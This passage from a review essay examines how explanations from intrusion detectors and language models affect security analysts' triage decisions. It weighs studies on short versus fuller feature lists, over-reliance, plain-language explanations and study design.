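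That safeguard depends on her noticing that something might be missing. If she closes the alert for a real attack, nobody in Tier 2 sees the fuller view. She could open it herself, but the analysts at Sandia rarely opened explanations that required extra steps.

A short explanation can still include the decisive fact. "A change record lists this address as the new backup provider" is much shorter than the server alert's ten features and far more useful. Rastogi and colleagues also recommend finding out which parts of an explanation reduce uncertainty or save time and showing those prominently. In the phishing example, this would put the device's owner and the macro in the Tier 1 view. The problem in that example is that certain kinds of fact are reserved for certain tiers, and doubling the length of every view would not fix it.

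Tier is also a poor substitute for experience. Several interviewees with at least three years in a SOC had less use for step-by-step guidance and basic descriptions of attacks but thought they could be invaluable to newcomers. A newcomer in Tier 1 therefore needs more explanation than an experienced colleague, but an explanation matched to her tier would give her less. CORTEX's profile includes both tier and experience, but the phishing example varies only with tier. In a SOC with two or three people, the same person may triage an alert, investigate it and rewrite the rule, so the explanation would have to change with the task.

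*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* proposes future systems that add detail automatically when an alert is severe or the analyst seems to hesitate, for example when she stops moving the cursor. This would help an analyst who is unsure, but one who is confidently wrong wouldn't hesitate. She would get the extra detail only if the alert was rated severe, so she could miss it when the detector underrates an attack.

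Organisations sometimes withhold detail on purpose. One interviewee in the study by Rastogi and colleagues said that restricted access kept them from getting deeper explanations, and a participant in the study by Mink and colleagues wanted to be able to redact explanations for customers. One good reason for such limits is that attackers can use explanations to find a detector's weaknesses, as Nadeem and colleagues point out.

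*AWARE-RG* builds these limits into the system by confining each explanation to the level of detail the analyst is authorised to see. This protects sensitive information, but it removes the option of asking for more detail, which is CORTEX's main safeguard for Tier 1. If the decisive fact is above her level, she can't get it without involving someone else, and she may not know it exists. The developers have evaluated the framework on one physical system and plan to study it with practitioners, when they could find out how often this happens.

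## Whether simplified explanations lead analysts to wrong decisions

A simplified explanation could easily cause an error. The ten-feature list for the server alert omits the features that lowered the score, so the analyst could think the case for theft is strong and escalate a backup. To show that this happens, an experiment would have to keep the alert and the detector the same, give some analysts a short explanation and others a fuller one, and find more wrong decisions among those given the short one. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with SOC analysts. Several studies use part of this design, and their results are mixed.

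Research on SOCs rarely tests decisions. Moosmann and colleagues searched for work that mentions SOCs, explanations, false alarms and user studies. They found 257 documents and identified 55 peer-reviewed papers with user studies. Thirty-four relied on interviews, and only 14 made clear that all participants were SOC professionals. The researchers were looking for studies in which practitioners triage alarms and explain their decisions, so they could have missed a comparison of short and full explanations, but such a comparison would probably have contained the same search terms.

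Among studies with analysts, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* comes closest to testing whether simplified explanations lead to wrong decisions. In it, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 alerts using four styles of explanation. Because the styles are different kinds of explanation, comparing them wouldn't show the effect of leaving something out.

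### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Moosmann and colleagues gave each of twelve analysts six alarms and 30 minutes to assess them all, for a total of 72 decisions. The analysts could use their usual tools.

| Alarm | Correct verdict | Analysts with the right verdict | Analysts who also gave a right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' normal traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
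| Machine contacting an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets on unstable WiFi | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Real | 10 | 4 |

Sixty of the 72 verdicts were correct. Moosmann and colleagues report that the analyst also gave a correct reason for 22 of these, although the figures for the six alarms add up to 23. They report the 22 as 37% of the 60 correct verdicts and as 39% of the 57 for which the analyst gave any reason.

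The 60 right verdicts are less impressive than they look, because an analyst who dismissed every alarm would have been right on four of the six. The correct answer for the connectivity check is also in doubt. The table of cases lists the check as a false alarm, but according to a footnote it was a true one, because that machine should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, the right verdicts fall from 60 to 54.

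Few analysts gave the right reason, but the others didn't necessarily all hold false beliefs. The researchers also rejected vague answers such as "this is suspicious", and they acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

The study involved no AI, so it shows only that people can make right decisions for wrong reasons. It can't show whether wrong reasons lead to wrong decisions, because its scoring rule never counted a reason as right if the decision was wrong.

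The study suggests that supplying more information may not be enough, because some analysts may not read it. Analysts often complained of missing information, such as what a machine was for or who owned an address, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. One of the three weakest performers finished in 18 minutes, was highly confident, and hadn't looked at the detailed fields.

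### More features and more missed spam

*Sage Advice?* (Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier Sandia experiment on spam that directly varied the length of the explanation. The 200 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each judged 80 emails, half of them spam, from facts such as whether the email contained a link or implied urgency. They always saw the model's verdict, sometimes with no explanation and sometimes with three or seven features and their SHAP values, in a graph or a table. The model was right 88% of the time for some participants and 50% of the time for the others.

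The number of features made no significant difference to participants' overall accuracy. Nyre-Yu and colleagues, summarising the experiment a year later, write that participants often agreed with the model and that the number of features did not significantly affect whether they agreed.

The original results contain an exception. When the model called a spam email harmless, participants were more likely to agree if they saw more features, especially in the group with the 88% model. Here longer explanations went with more errors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if short lists were the problem.

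The exception rests on few observations. Participants with the 88% model each saw only five missed spam emails, one with each display. If the 200 people were split evenly, that gives about 100 answers per display. The pattern could also be a chance finding, because it came from one of several analyses, a three-way interaction between the type of error, the display and the model's accuracy.

The experiment also produced its errors in an unrealistic way. The real model had classified all 80 emails correctly, so the researchers created mistakes by reversing the verdict while keeping the features and their values. A missed spam email therefore came with the reasons that had led the model to call it spam. Genuine SHAP values can't contradict the verdict in this way, because the full set adds up to the model's output. Participants may have been reassured by the amount of explanation without checking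 whether it supported the verdict. Stites and colleagues list the reversed verdicts among their caveats and expect expertise to change how people rely on a model.

False alarms followed a different pattern, which an average over both kinds of error would have hidden. Participants with the 88% model were better than those with the 50% model at spotting harmless emails that their model had called spam, even though they saw fewer of these errors. The researchers suggest that a generally accurate model may have helped people learn to recognise these false alarms.

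### Shorter reports on web addresses

Another experiment found that people made more mistakes when they got less information. In *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021), 153 people judged online whether web addresses were safe. They were right 93% of the time with a comprehensive report on the address, 83% with a summary, and 65% when the display only highlighted the domain name.

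This study is the closest thing to a direct test of simplification in security, but its reports described the web address itself rather than breaking down a detector's score. The participants weren't SOC analysts.

That difference in content may explain why the two experiments disagree. Each fact missing from a summary of a web address could have helped someone judge the address. In the spam experiment, participants were already using facts about the emails to judge them, and the longer lists mainly told them more about the model's supposed reasons. If so, shortening a list of SHAP values could be harmless, while shortening a list of facts about the event would harm decisions. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it would be a mistake to assume that all simplification has the same effect.

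Even the summary led to 18 percentage points more correct answers than highlighting alone. An analyst with no time for a full report might do much better with a good summary than with almost no explanation.

### Confident wording and early mistakes

The server screen also simplifies by labelling a borderline transfer "malicious". Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that such wording affects decisions. Participants in a simulated SOC triaged a sequence of alerts while an AI tool gave recommendations, some of which were misleading. They were more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tool's tone when justifying their acceptance.

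The tool's early performance also seemed to affect how much participants relied on it. Some gradually accepted more recommendations and decided faster. Others received a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking and overriding the tool, even when its later advice was right.

Both findings are plausible, but readers can't judge how large or reliable the effects are because Malamas and Koutras don't give the number of participants or alerts and report no statistical tests or effect sizes. Not all participants were professional analysts.

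In Malamas and Koutras's study, all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, and the tool behaved the same way for everyone, so it's unclear how only some of them could have met an early error. The comparison may be between participants who noticed the error and those who didn't, but people who notice errors may be more careful throughout. The fixed order also suggests that assertive and hedged wording appeared on different alerts. Malamas and Koutras say that wording mattered even when the alerts were of equal quality, but they don't describe how they matched them.

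A better test would show the same alert to two randomly chosen groups of analysts, labeled "malicious" for one group and "slightly more likely malicious than not" for the other. If the shorter label misleads analysts, more people in the first group would escalate the backup. People in the second group might also dismiss more real attacks, so the test would need to include real attacks as well as false alarms.

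### The cost of reading more

A fuller explanation takes time to read, which may cause an analyst to make mistakes elsewhere. Malamas and Koutras write that explanations give analysts more to interpret and can change their attention and workload, citing Zhong and Yayla's *Cognitive Impacts of Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Incident Response: Challenges and Propositions* (2025). Malamas and Koutras cite no error rates from that article.

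From work with security professionals, Singh and Mulgund similarly conclude that explanations shift mental effort rather than remove it (*How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, 2025). According to University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, analysts who once sorted hundreds of minor alerts may now get fewer cases, each with dense supporting information. Singh calls this "explanation load".

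The experiments give only limited support for the claim that simplified explanations lead analysts to wrong decisions. People in the spam study answered faster with no explanation than with the seven-feature table. But Roch and colleagues found that explanations didn't increase perceived task load when people with security knowledge decided which internet domains to block.

Small delays could still matter in a busy SOC. If a fuller explanation takes an extra 30 seconds to read, an analyst with 200 alerts needs another 100 minutes to read them all. She might make fewer errors on the alerts she reads but leave more alerts unread. An experiment that counts only errors per alert would miss any increase in unread alerts.

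### Over-reliance outside security

Researchers in other fields have tested more directly whether explanations make people accept wrong advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people judged whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each person made twelve judgments with advice from an AI model, and 102 of them, chosen at random, also saw a short SHAP explanation.

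The researchers counted how often people abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice, and how often they corrected a wrong answer by following right advice. The model was about 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it produce clear errors. They used its actual output and SHAP values, which avoided the contradiction in the spam experiment.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it was more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes switched to wrong answers more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from wrong to right answers.

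This is good reason to take over-reliance seriously, but the attitudes may not have caused the errors, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the level of trust. They also measured trust and responsibility after the twelve judgments, and someone who has just followed the AI's advice may rate the AI as competent just to seem consistent. These opposing associations alone don't show that the group with explanations made more mistakes overall.

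The result may not carry over to analysts either. Explanations lowered trust in the experiment by Roch and colleagues, and participants' comments suggested that they used their own criteria to decide. If so, the tendency of explanations to cause errors by raising trust could be weak or reversed in experts. However, analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant. Neither the domain-blocking experiment nor the car experiment compared a short explanation with a fuller one.

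According to Cau (2025), researchers still debate whether explanations improve accuracy and appropriate reliance, and people may agree with an AI more if they are told it is highly accurate. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own study, reports that confidence cues can guide how much people rely on an AI but need careful calibration. Adding the model's confidence to an explanation could therefore increase errors if that confidence is wrong.

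### The missing experiment

A direct test could randomly assign analysts to one of four versions of the same screen. For the server alert, they would look like this:

| Version | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The alert and the label "malicious" |
| Short list | The same, plus the ten features |
| List with total and confidence | The same, plus each feature's contribution, the total for all other features (−1.2), the probability (0.55) and the alert threshold (0.50) |
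| Context | The alert and label, plus the server's role, related alerts and the change record for the backup |

The short list and the list with total and confidence explain the same detector's output, so comparing them tests the effect of leaving those details out. The maintainers whom Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed asked for almost exactly these additions. Comparing the short list with no explanation would show whether the list does any harm or good. The context version tests something different, because it gives analysts facts that the detector may never have had.

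The researchers should mainly measure how often analysts accept the detector's verdict when it is wrong. They would also have to measure how often analysts reject correct verdicts, because otherwise a screen that made analysts distrust every verdict would look like a success. They could also ask analysts what they believe about the detector, such as whether it would have flagged the same transfer at noon.

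Suppose analysts accept 30% of wrong verdicts with the fuller list and 45% with the short one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

Decisions by the same analyst aren't independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each analyst judges eight alerts that the detector got wrong, and the correlation between one analyst's decisions is 0.1, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, to 272. At eight decisions each, that takes 34 analysts per version, or 136 in total.

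The 30%, the 45% and the correlation are all assumptions, and the required number is sensitive to them:

| Change to the plan | Analysts per version | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 136 |
| Stricter significance level, to allow for comparing the short list with each of the other three versions | 46 | 184 |
| Separate results for false alarms and missed attacks, with four of each | 52 | 208 |
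| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 62 | 248 |
| Wrong acceptance rises only to 37.5% | 132 | 528 |

A typical SOC has at most ten people, so even the smallest version of the study would need volunteers from at least 14 centres. Recruiting enough people is feasible, since Roch and colleagues recruited 139 with security knowledge. The study would need fewer analysts if each one used all four versions of the explanation on different alerts. But analysts who have seen that the unlisted features can cancel half the score may start to allow for them when they get the short list.

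The eight wrong verdicts also need to be hidden among enough right ones. If half the verdicts were wrong, analysts would soon learn to distrust the detector, and the spam experiment suggests that people treat such a model differently. For the detector to be right 87.5% of the time, each analyst would need to review 64 alerts, which would take more than five hours at the five minutes per alert that Moosmann and colleagues allowed. With 40 alerts, the detector would be right 80% of the time and the session would take three hours and twenty minutes.

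The choice of alerts could determine the result. The list with total and confidence should help most with alerts near the threshold, and the context version will do well if the researchers choose only false alarms that a change record can explain. They should therefore draw alerts at random from a real queue, or at least set the mix of alert types beforehand and report the results for each type.

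The experiment should show the explanation on the main screen, because the Sandia analysts seldom opened one that took extra steps to reach. If the extra information required a click, few analysts might see it, and the experiment would mostly measure the effect of requiring the click.

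## Whether added context and plain language improve decisions

Some researchers have built tools that add context to an alert or replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. Two small security experiments scored people's decisions with such tools and found sizeable gains, but one included no working analysts and the other compared explanations only with one another. Much of the remaining evidence is people's ratings of explanations, and people can prefer an explanation that does not improve their accuracy.

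### Suggesting where to look

An analyst investigating the server alert could look up dozens of facts, most of which wouldn't distinguish a theft from a backup. ContextBuddy, which Singh, Chhetri and colleagues built in 2025, suggests which facts to check. It uses imitation learning, meaning that it learns from records of what analysts did in past investigations. It treats an investigation as a series of choices about which piece of context to consult, and predicts what an analyst would choose given the alert's characteristics. If analysts usually opened the change calendar after a large transfer at night, it would suggest doing the same.

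ContextBuddy's developers first tested it with simulated analysts, programs trained to classify alerts from two public collections of network traffic. With ContextBuddy's suggestions, the programs' F1 scores rose by 2.5% on one collection and 9% on the other, UNSW-NB15. A detector can recognise attacks in UNSW-NB15 by the machine that sent them, so some of the larger gain could come from suggestions that point to this quirk of the data.

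Thirteen people who were not SOC analysts then classified alerts with and without the tool. One-time suggestions raised their accuracy by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%. The 21.1% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. Someone who had been right 60% of the time would reach about 73% if it is relative and 81% if it is in percentage points.

Either would be a substantial gain, and participants also decided faster, so they didn't simply become more careful. But the tool shows novices where to look first, which experienced analysts already know, so experts may gain much less. The tool can also pass on bad habits, because it learns what analysts consulted, not whether they needed it. Training it only on investigations that ended in a correct verdict wouldn't fully solve this, because analysts often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as Moosmann and colleagues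 found.

### Explaining a packet from its specification

With ContextBuddy, the analyst interprets whatever she finds. In *PAIEL*, Kaneko, Okada and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the interpreting. Their system explains single packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. It works with BACnet, a protocol that controls building equipment, and DNP3, which is common in power systems. Few analysts know such protocols well.

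The system reads the packet's command and looks it up in a database built from the protocol's specification. It also searches the specification documents for related passages, then gives the model all of these results along with the packet. In one example, a packet contained the entry "Record Data: 12". The model's explanation treated 12 as the data's length in bytes until the specification was added, when it correctly described the packet as writing the value 12 to a file.

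The average scores don't show the gain in accuracy that this example suggests. A network expert among the authors rated explanations of 19 recordings from a working building network, all of which contained security alerts. The added context raised the average score for relevance from 3.18 to 3.82 out of 5, while accuracy went from 4.86 to 4.84. Accuracy was already close to the maximum, so it had little room to improve.

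Kaneko and colleagues also report a gain in faithfulness, by which they mean agreement with the retrieved documents. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged what share of an explanation's statements the documents supported. For BACnet, the average was 0.876 with the full system and 0.844 with document search alone. The system has no access to the detector, so its explanations provide evidence about the event but can't be faithful to the detector's computation, which is the kind of faithfulness that matters for a feature list.

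Seven SOC analysts then compared explanations of their own packet files with and without the added context. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, included these:

| | Language model alone | With protocol context |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Reduces overall analysis time | 3.86 | 4.43 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Readability | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Helps tell normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

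The last row is the closest to a triage decision, and context didn't help there. The drop of 0.14 is equivalent to one of the seven analysts rating one point lower, so it isn't evidence of harm either. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that protocol-level explanations aren't sufficient for this purpose. That makes sense, because a specification shows that a packet writes to a file but not whether a technician had permission to write to it. Similarly, a good explanation of how file transfers work wouldn't show whether the transfer in the server alert was permitted.

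The analysts wanted to use the system and believed it would save time, but nobody timed them or scored their verdicts.

### Asking a language model why the detector fired

Language models can also explain a detector's predictions in words. For *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on each of three intrusion datasets. They then asked two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which features most influenced each detector's predictions. The language models received descriptions of the detector and its features, 50 rows of data and 50 rows of predictions, but no SHAP or LIME values.

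Freitas and colleagues scored each answer by the share of its top three features that were also in the top three from SHAP or LIME. GPT-5 averaged 0.67 and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.33. On the first dataset, both models ranked the "user agent", the name a program gives itself when it contacts a website, highly, although its SHAP importance was close to zero.

Chance alone would produce some of this agreement. The first dataset has six features, so three picked at random would match an average of 1.5 of the reference features, for a score of 0.50. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.33 on that dataset, which is below this average. On the third dataset, which has 41 features, GPT-5 matched one feature and GPT-OSS-20B matched none.

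GPT-5 agreed fully with SHAP and LIME only on the second dataset, where the important features were failed logins, login attempts and the reputation of the address. Anyone who knows about attacks might guess those features without seeing the detector. The models seem to have described what usually makes traffic suspicious. This makes their explanations plausible, but they are faithful only when the detector works the same way.

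Freitas and colleagues report that adding SHAP and LIME values to the prompt substantially improved fidelity, though they give no score for these answers. An improvement is expected because the prompt then contains the reference answer, so the language model only has to put a list into sentences instead of working out what the detector did.

### Errors that survive the translation

Language models don't always explain decisions accurately. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. Each prompt included the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, along with those values. The models still made plausible but false statements, and particular feature values tended to trigger them. More faithful models made fewer, so these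 errors may well become rarer.

Software can catch some errors in plain-language explanations. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one program extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. A second program then sends corrections to the writer, such as changing a feature's influence from positive to negative.

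But a text can pass this check and still misdescribe the detector. *How good is my story?* (2024) acknowledges that agreeing with a SHAP table means agreeing with the model only if the table is faithful. Conditional SHAP, for example, can give credit to a feature that the detector ignores, and a language model that copies the table correctly will then describe that feature to the analyst as one the detector relied on. A paragraph about the ten largest values will also omit the unlisted features that lowered the server alert's score.

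Fluent text may make such errors harder to notice, because a language model tends to supply reasons that a table doesn't contain. The SHAP table that Eriksson and Grov showed to analysts ranked a time to live of 254 highly, which was probably a quirk of how the training data were made. A bare "254" might puzzle an analyst. A language model could add that unusual values sometimes indicate forged traffic, which would make the feature look like a sign of an attack even if the text reported its rank, sign and value correctly.

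*How good is my story?* treats added reasons of this kind as assumptions that can't be checked against the SHAP table. It explores other measures for them, such as perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. A common but false reason could score well, so perplexity is closer to a test of plausibility than of truth.

Summaries of whole incidents have similar problems. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or added inaccuracies. Summaries that people and a language model wrote together could reduce effort and were more readable and consistent.

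### Preference and accuracy

Freitas and colleagues found that most readers preferred written explanations to plots. They showed 38 people plots of SHAP and LIME values and two texts based on the same values, one written by GPT-5 and the other by GPT-OSS-20B. When asked which version was most useful, 22 people chose GPT-5's text, 13 chose GPT-OSS-20B's and three chose the plots. Only six of the 38 rated their knowledge of cybersecurity as advanced or specialist.

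The participants didn't judge any alerts, so the study can't show whether the text they preferred would have improved their verdicts. It also can't show whether they would have noticed a false explanation, because the researchers left out the texts that the models had written without SHAP or LIME. GPT-5's text was the favourite, but 19 participants considered it technically adequate, compared with 21 for the plots.

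Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect decisions outside security. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw only that, and the rest also saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

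The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. A further analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Relying more on a fairly accurate AI can improve people's accuracy very little. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If people followed it five percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their overall accuracy would gain 3.5 points from the cases it got right and lose 1.5 from the others, for a net gain of two points. This gain could disappear if reliance increased more when GPT-4o was wrong than when it was right.

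The most persuasive texts didn't increase reliance further, and they slowed people down. In Malamas and Koutras's simulated SOC, by contrast, participants accepted assertively worded advice more often. The most persuasive texts contained a lot of exaggerated language, which may have put people off.

Participants also learned after each answer whether it was right. Tier 1 analysts rarely get this feedback, especially when they close an alert, so they are less likely to notice that convincing explanations sometimes accompany wrong predictions. Security practitioners seem aware of this danger. Those Thurner and colleagues studied ranked over-reliance on language models above the models' tendency to make things up.

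### Four styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, by Mona Rajhans of Palo Alto Networks, has the advantage of testing decisions about security alerts. Its 24 participants classified alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation, and each participant used every kind for four alerts:

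- **Confidence:** bars and colours that showed how likely the AI considered its answer to be right.
- **Plain language:** two or three sentences that moved from an observation to a conclusion.
- **Counterfactual:** a statement of what would have changed the result, such as the address not being on a list of known threats. Some alerts had sliders for trying other values.
- **Hybrid:** a confidence bar, with a written reason available on request.

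| | Confidence | Plain language | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Rajhans found that explanation style had a significant effect on every measure. The hybrid and counterfactual styles each led to significantly more correct decisions than confidence or plain language alone. The difference between the hybrid and counterfactual styles was not significant.

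The reported effect on accuracy is surprisingly strong. The usual test divides the variation between styles by the leftover variation in people's scores, which gave a ratio of 18.42. Each person judged only four alerts per style, so scores could move only in steps of 25 percentage points. If each answer was independently right at the average rate for its style, the ratio would be about 2.9, only just above the level needed for significance. A much higher ratio is possible if nearly everyone got the same alerts right and the same ones wrong, but then the result depends heavily on which alerts went with which style. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but doesn't describe rotating the alerts among them, so the hybrid may have had easier alerts.

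The study also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, or how well participants did when it was wrong. If its recommendations were right 90% of the time, participants with the best explanation would have done better to follow every one. If they were right 60% of the time, those participants corrected many mistakes. The rate of changed decisions doesn't show which happened, because it includes changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Rajhans calls the questionnaire's trust score "trust calibration", but a high score means only that someone trusted the AI, whether or not that trust was warranted.

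Plain language was the fastest style but had the second-lowest accuracy. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted the plain-language sentences uncritically, yet recommends plain language as the main style for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as the next step. Junior analysts would then start with the style most likely to mislead them, and would see counterfactuals, which had higher accuracy, only if they asked for them.

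The speed differences are too small to matter much. Analysts were 4.5 seconds faster per alert with the fastest style than with the slowest, which adds up to 15 minutes over 200 alerts. Real alerts often take many minutes, mostly spent gathering information that Rajhans's participants already had on their screens. Every style came with related events and a risk score for the machine, so the experiment compared forms of explanation but did not test whether adding context helps.

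### The work of interpreting explanations

Explanations can create work before or after a decision. The University at Buffalo describes interviews with 32 professionals, including threat intelligence analysts and chief information security officers. The abstract of Singh and Mulgund's paper gives the number as 12, so the university's figure may include later interviews.

The explanations consisted of confidence scores, rankings of influential features and records of where evidence came from. Interviewees asked both whether the AI was right and whether they could defend a decision to auditors, regulators or lawyers. When a person and the AI disagreed, organisations used second opinions, dual approvals and written justifications for overriding the AI.

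These procedures can catch errors, but they may also make it easier to agree with the AI than to overrule it. An analyst who closes the server alert against the AI's advice has to write a justification, while one who escalates it can paste in the AI's explanation. If that explanation is well written, it would help her defend the escalation even if the transfer was the backup. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and they didn't measure time or errors.

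Trust also rose after visible successes and fell after errors or well-known failures. An analyst might therefore rely on an explanation one month and dismiss the same explanation the next, which an hour-long test would not show.

### Decisions, speed and liking

Only some of the evidence about context and plain language concerns whether people decided correctly:

| | Participants | Scored decisions | Timed people |
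|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBuddy | 13 people who were not SOC analysts | Yes | Yes |
| *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* | 12 analysts, 12 students | Yes | Yes |
| Marusich and colleagues | 320 people, outside security | Yes | Yes |
| CORTEX pilot | Analysts, number not reported | No | Yes |
| Kaneko and colleagues | 7 analysts | No | No |
| Freitas and colleagues | 38 people, 6 with advanced knowledge | No | No |

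The two studies in the bottom rows measured liking, and their participants clearly preferred the more elaborate text. But Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from written explanations, and Roch and colleagues found no gain in performance among people who knew about security. The evidence that plain language improves decisions is therefore weak. There is better evidence for pointing people to relevant context, but it comes mainly from novices.

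The field's own standards may leave it unclear whether a tool improves analysts' decisions. For language models that assist analysts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring invented statements, investigation time, workload and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the input. A tool could do well on all four while analysts wrongly dismissed more alerts about real attacks. Thurner and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure with and without a language model. The researchers would vary whether the model showed its reasoning, sources or confidence, to see which of these leads analysts to rely on it too much.

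## What a context-aware explanation would have to show

The failures in the earlier examples suggest that the server screen should have told the analyst how strongly the detector's output points to an attack, what that means for her decision, what the organisation's own records show about the transfer, and where each fact comes from. Nobody appears to have tested a screen with all four parts on analysts, so the design below is based on known failures and some arithmetic. It may improve decisions less than one would hope.

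### Describing the score

The ten-feature list did not show that the other features together lowered the score. An explanation that uses attributions should therefore start with the net result and then show the totals behind it, including the −1.2 from the unlisted features. Because an analyst can't check that −1.2 on its own, the screen should also name any unlisted feature that stands out.

These numbers also need a stated comparison set. For two of their explanation methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the usual all-zero reference record, which few analysts would want to compare an alert with, with a real training record close to the detector's decision threshold. For SHAP, they used harmless traffic as the background. Comparing the server alert with harmless traffic shows why it looks worse than normal, while comparing it with a record near the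 threshold shows which features pushed it over that threshold.

Stating the comparison would also explain some of the disagreement between methods. When integrated gradients and DeepLIFT explained the same neural network with the same kind of reference, their rankings had a correlation above 0.91 on two collections of traffic and 0.971 on a third. The average correlation across all protocol-aware configurations was only 0.366. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are mathematically similar, which probably accounts for part of their agreement. Still, an explanation can state its comparison in a short line, such as "compared with this server's harmless night transfers over the past 90 days." Mohseni and colleagues likewise accept SHAP as a limited diagnostic for malware if someone states the data distribution and checks the result against domain knowledge.

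Related features should appear as one item, since redundant features can split the credit for a single fact. Four of the ten features on the server screen describe the size and speed of the transfer, and one of them, the transfer rate, is just the bytes sent divided by the length of the session. Three more describe the destination. The ten features could become four lines:

| Group | Contribution (log-odds) |
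|---|---|
| Size and speed | +1.0 |
| Destination | +0.8 |
| Hour of day | +0.4 |
| Port and program | +0.2 |

Grouping doesn't reveal interactions between the groups. If size matters to this detector only at night, the screen should show the joint effect of size and hour.

### EXP-SEC

*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a system that applies some of these ideas. It works in three stages to explain alerts from neural networks that monitor network traffic.

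First, a forensic module isolates the packets or connection that probably caused the alert. Unlike the Sandia tool, this gives the analyst something to inspect.

Next, an explanation module finds the features that mattered, allowing for groups that overlap and differ in importance. Overlap is common in network data. The transfer rate, for example, belongs with size but also depends on the destination, because a distant or slow machine receives data more slowly. If the transfer rate contributed +0.3 and counted fully towards both groups, the four lines above would add up to +2.7 instead of +2.4. A display therefore has to divide the shared credit or mark it as shared.

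Finally, a mapping module translates the result into terms analysts use. For the server alert, a high ratio of bytes sent to bytes received could become "this server sent far more data than it received".

Kumar and Thing compared EXP-SEC with xNIDS, an earlier system that also groups related features. The two performed similarly on three conventional measures: descriptive accuracy (how much the detector's output changes when supposedly important features are removed), sparsity (how few features are assigned most of the importance) and stability (how similar repeated explanations are). EXP-SEC did better on measures that account for groups and overlap.

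That result is useful, but EXP-SEC won on measures that favor the abilities it was designed to have. The tests also leave out the two stages an analyst would notice most, so a good score for descriptive accuracy doesn't show that the forensic module picked the right packets or that the translation was correct. Kumar and Thing demonstrate the analyst-friendly format on one detector, but this can't show whether analysts who use the format make fewer mistakes.

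### Keeping evidence apart from the detector's reasons

Translation is risky because a description of the detector can easily turn into a claim about the event. For example, "this server sent far more than it received" is a fact about the traffic, but the detector's score alone can't support the conclusion that the server leaked data.

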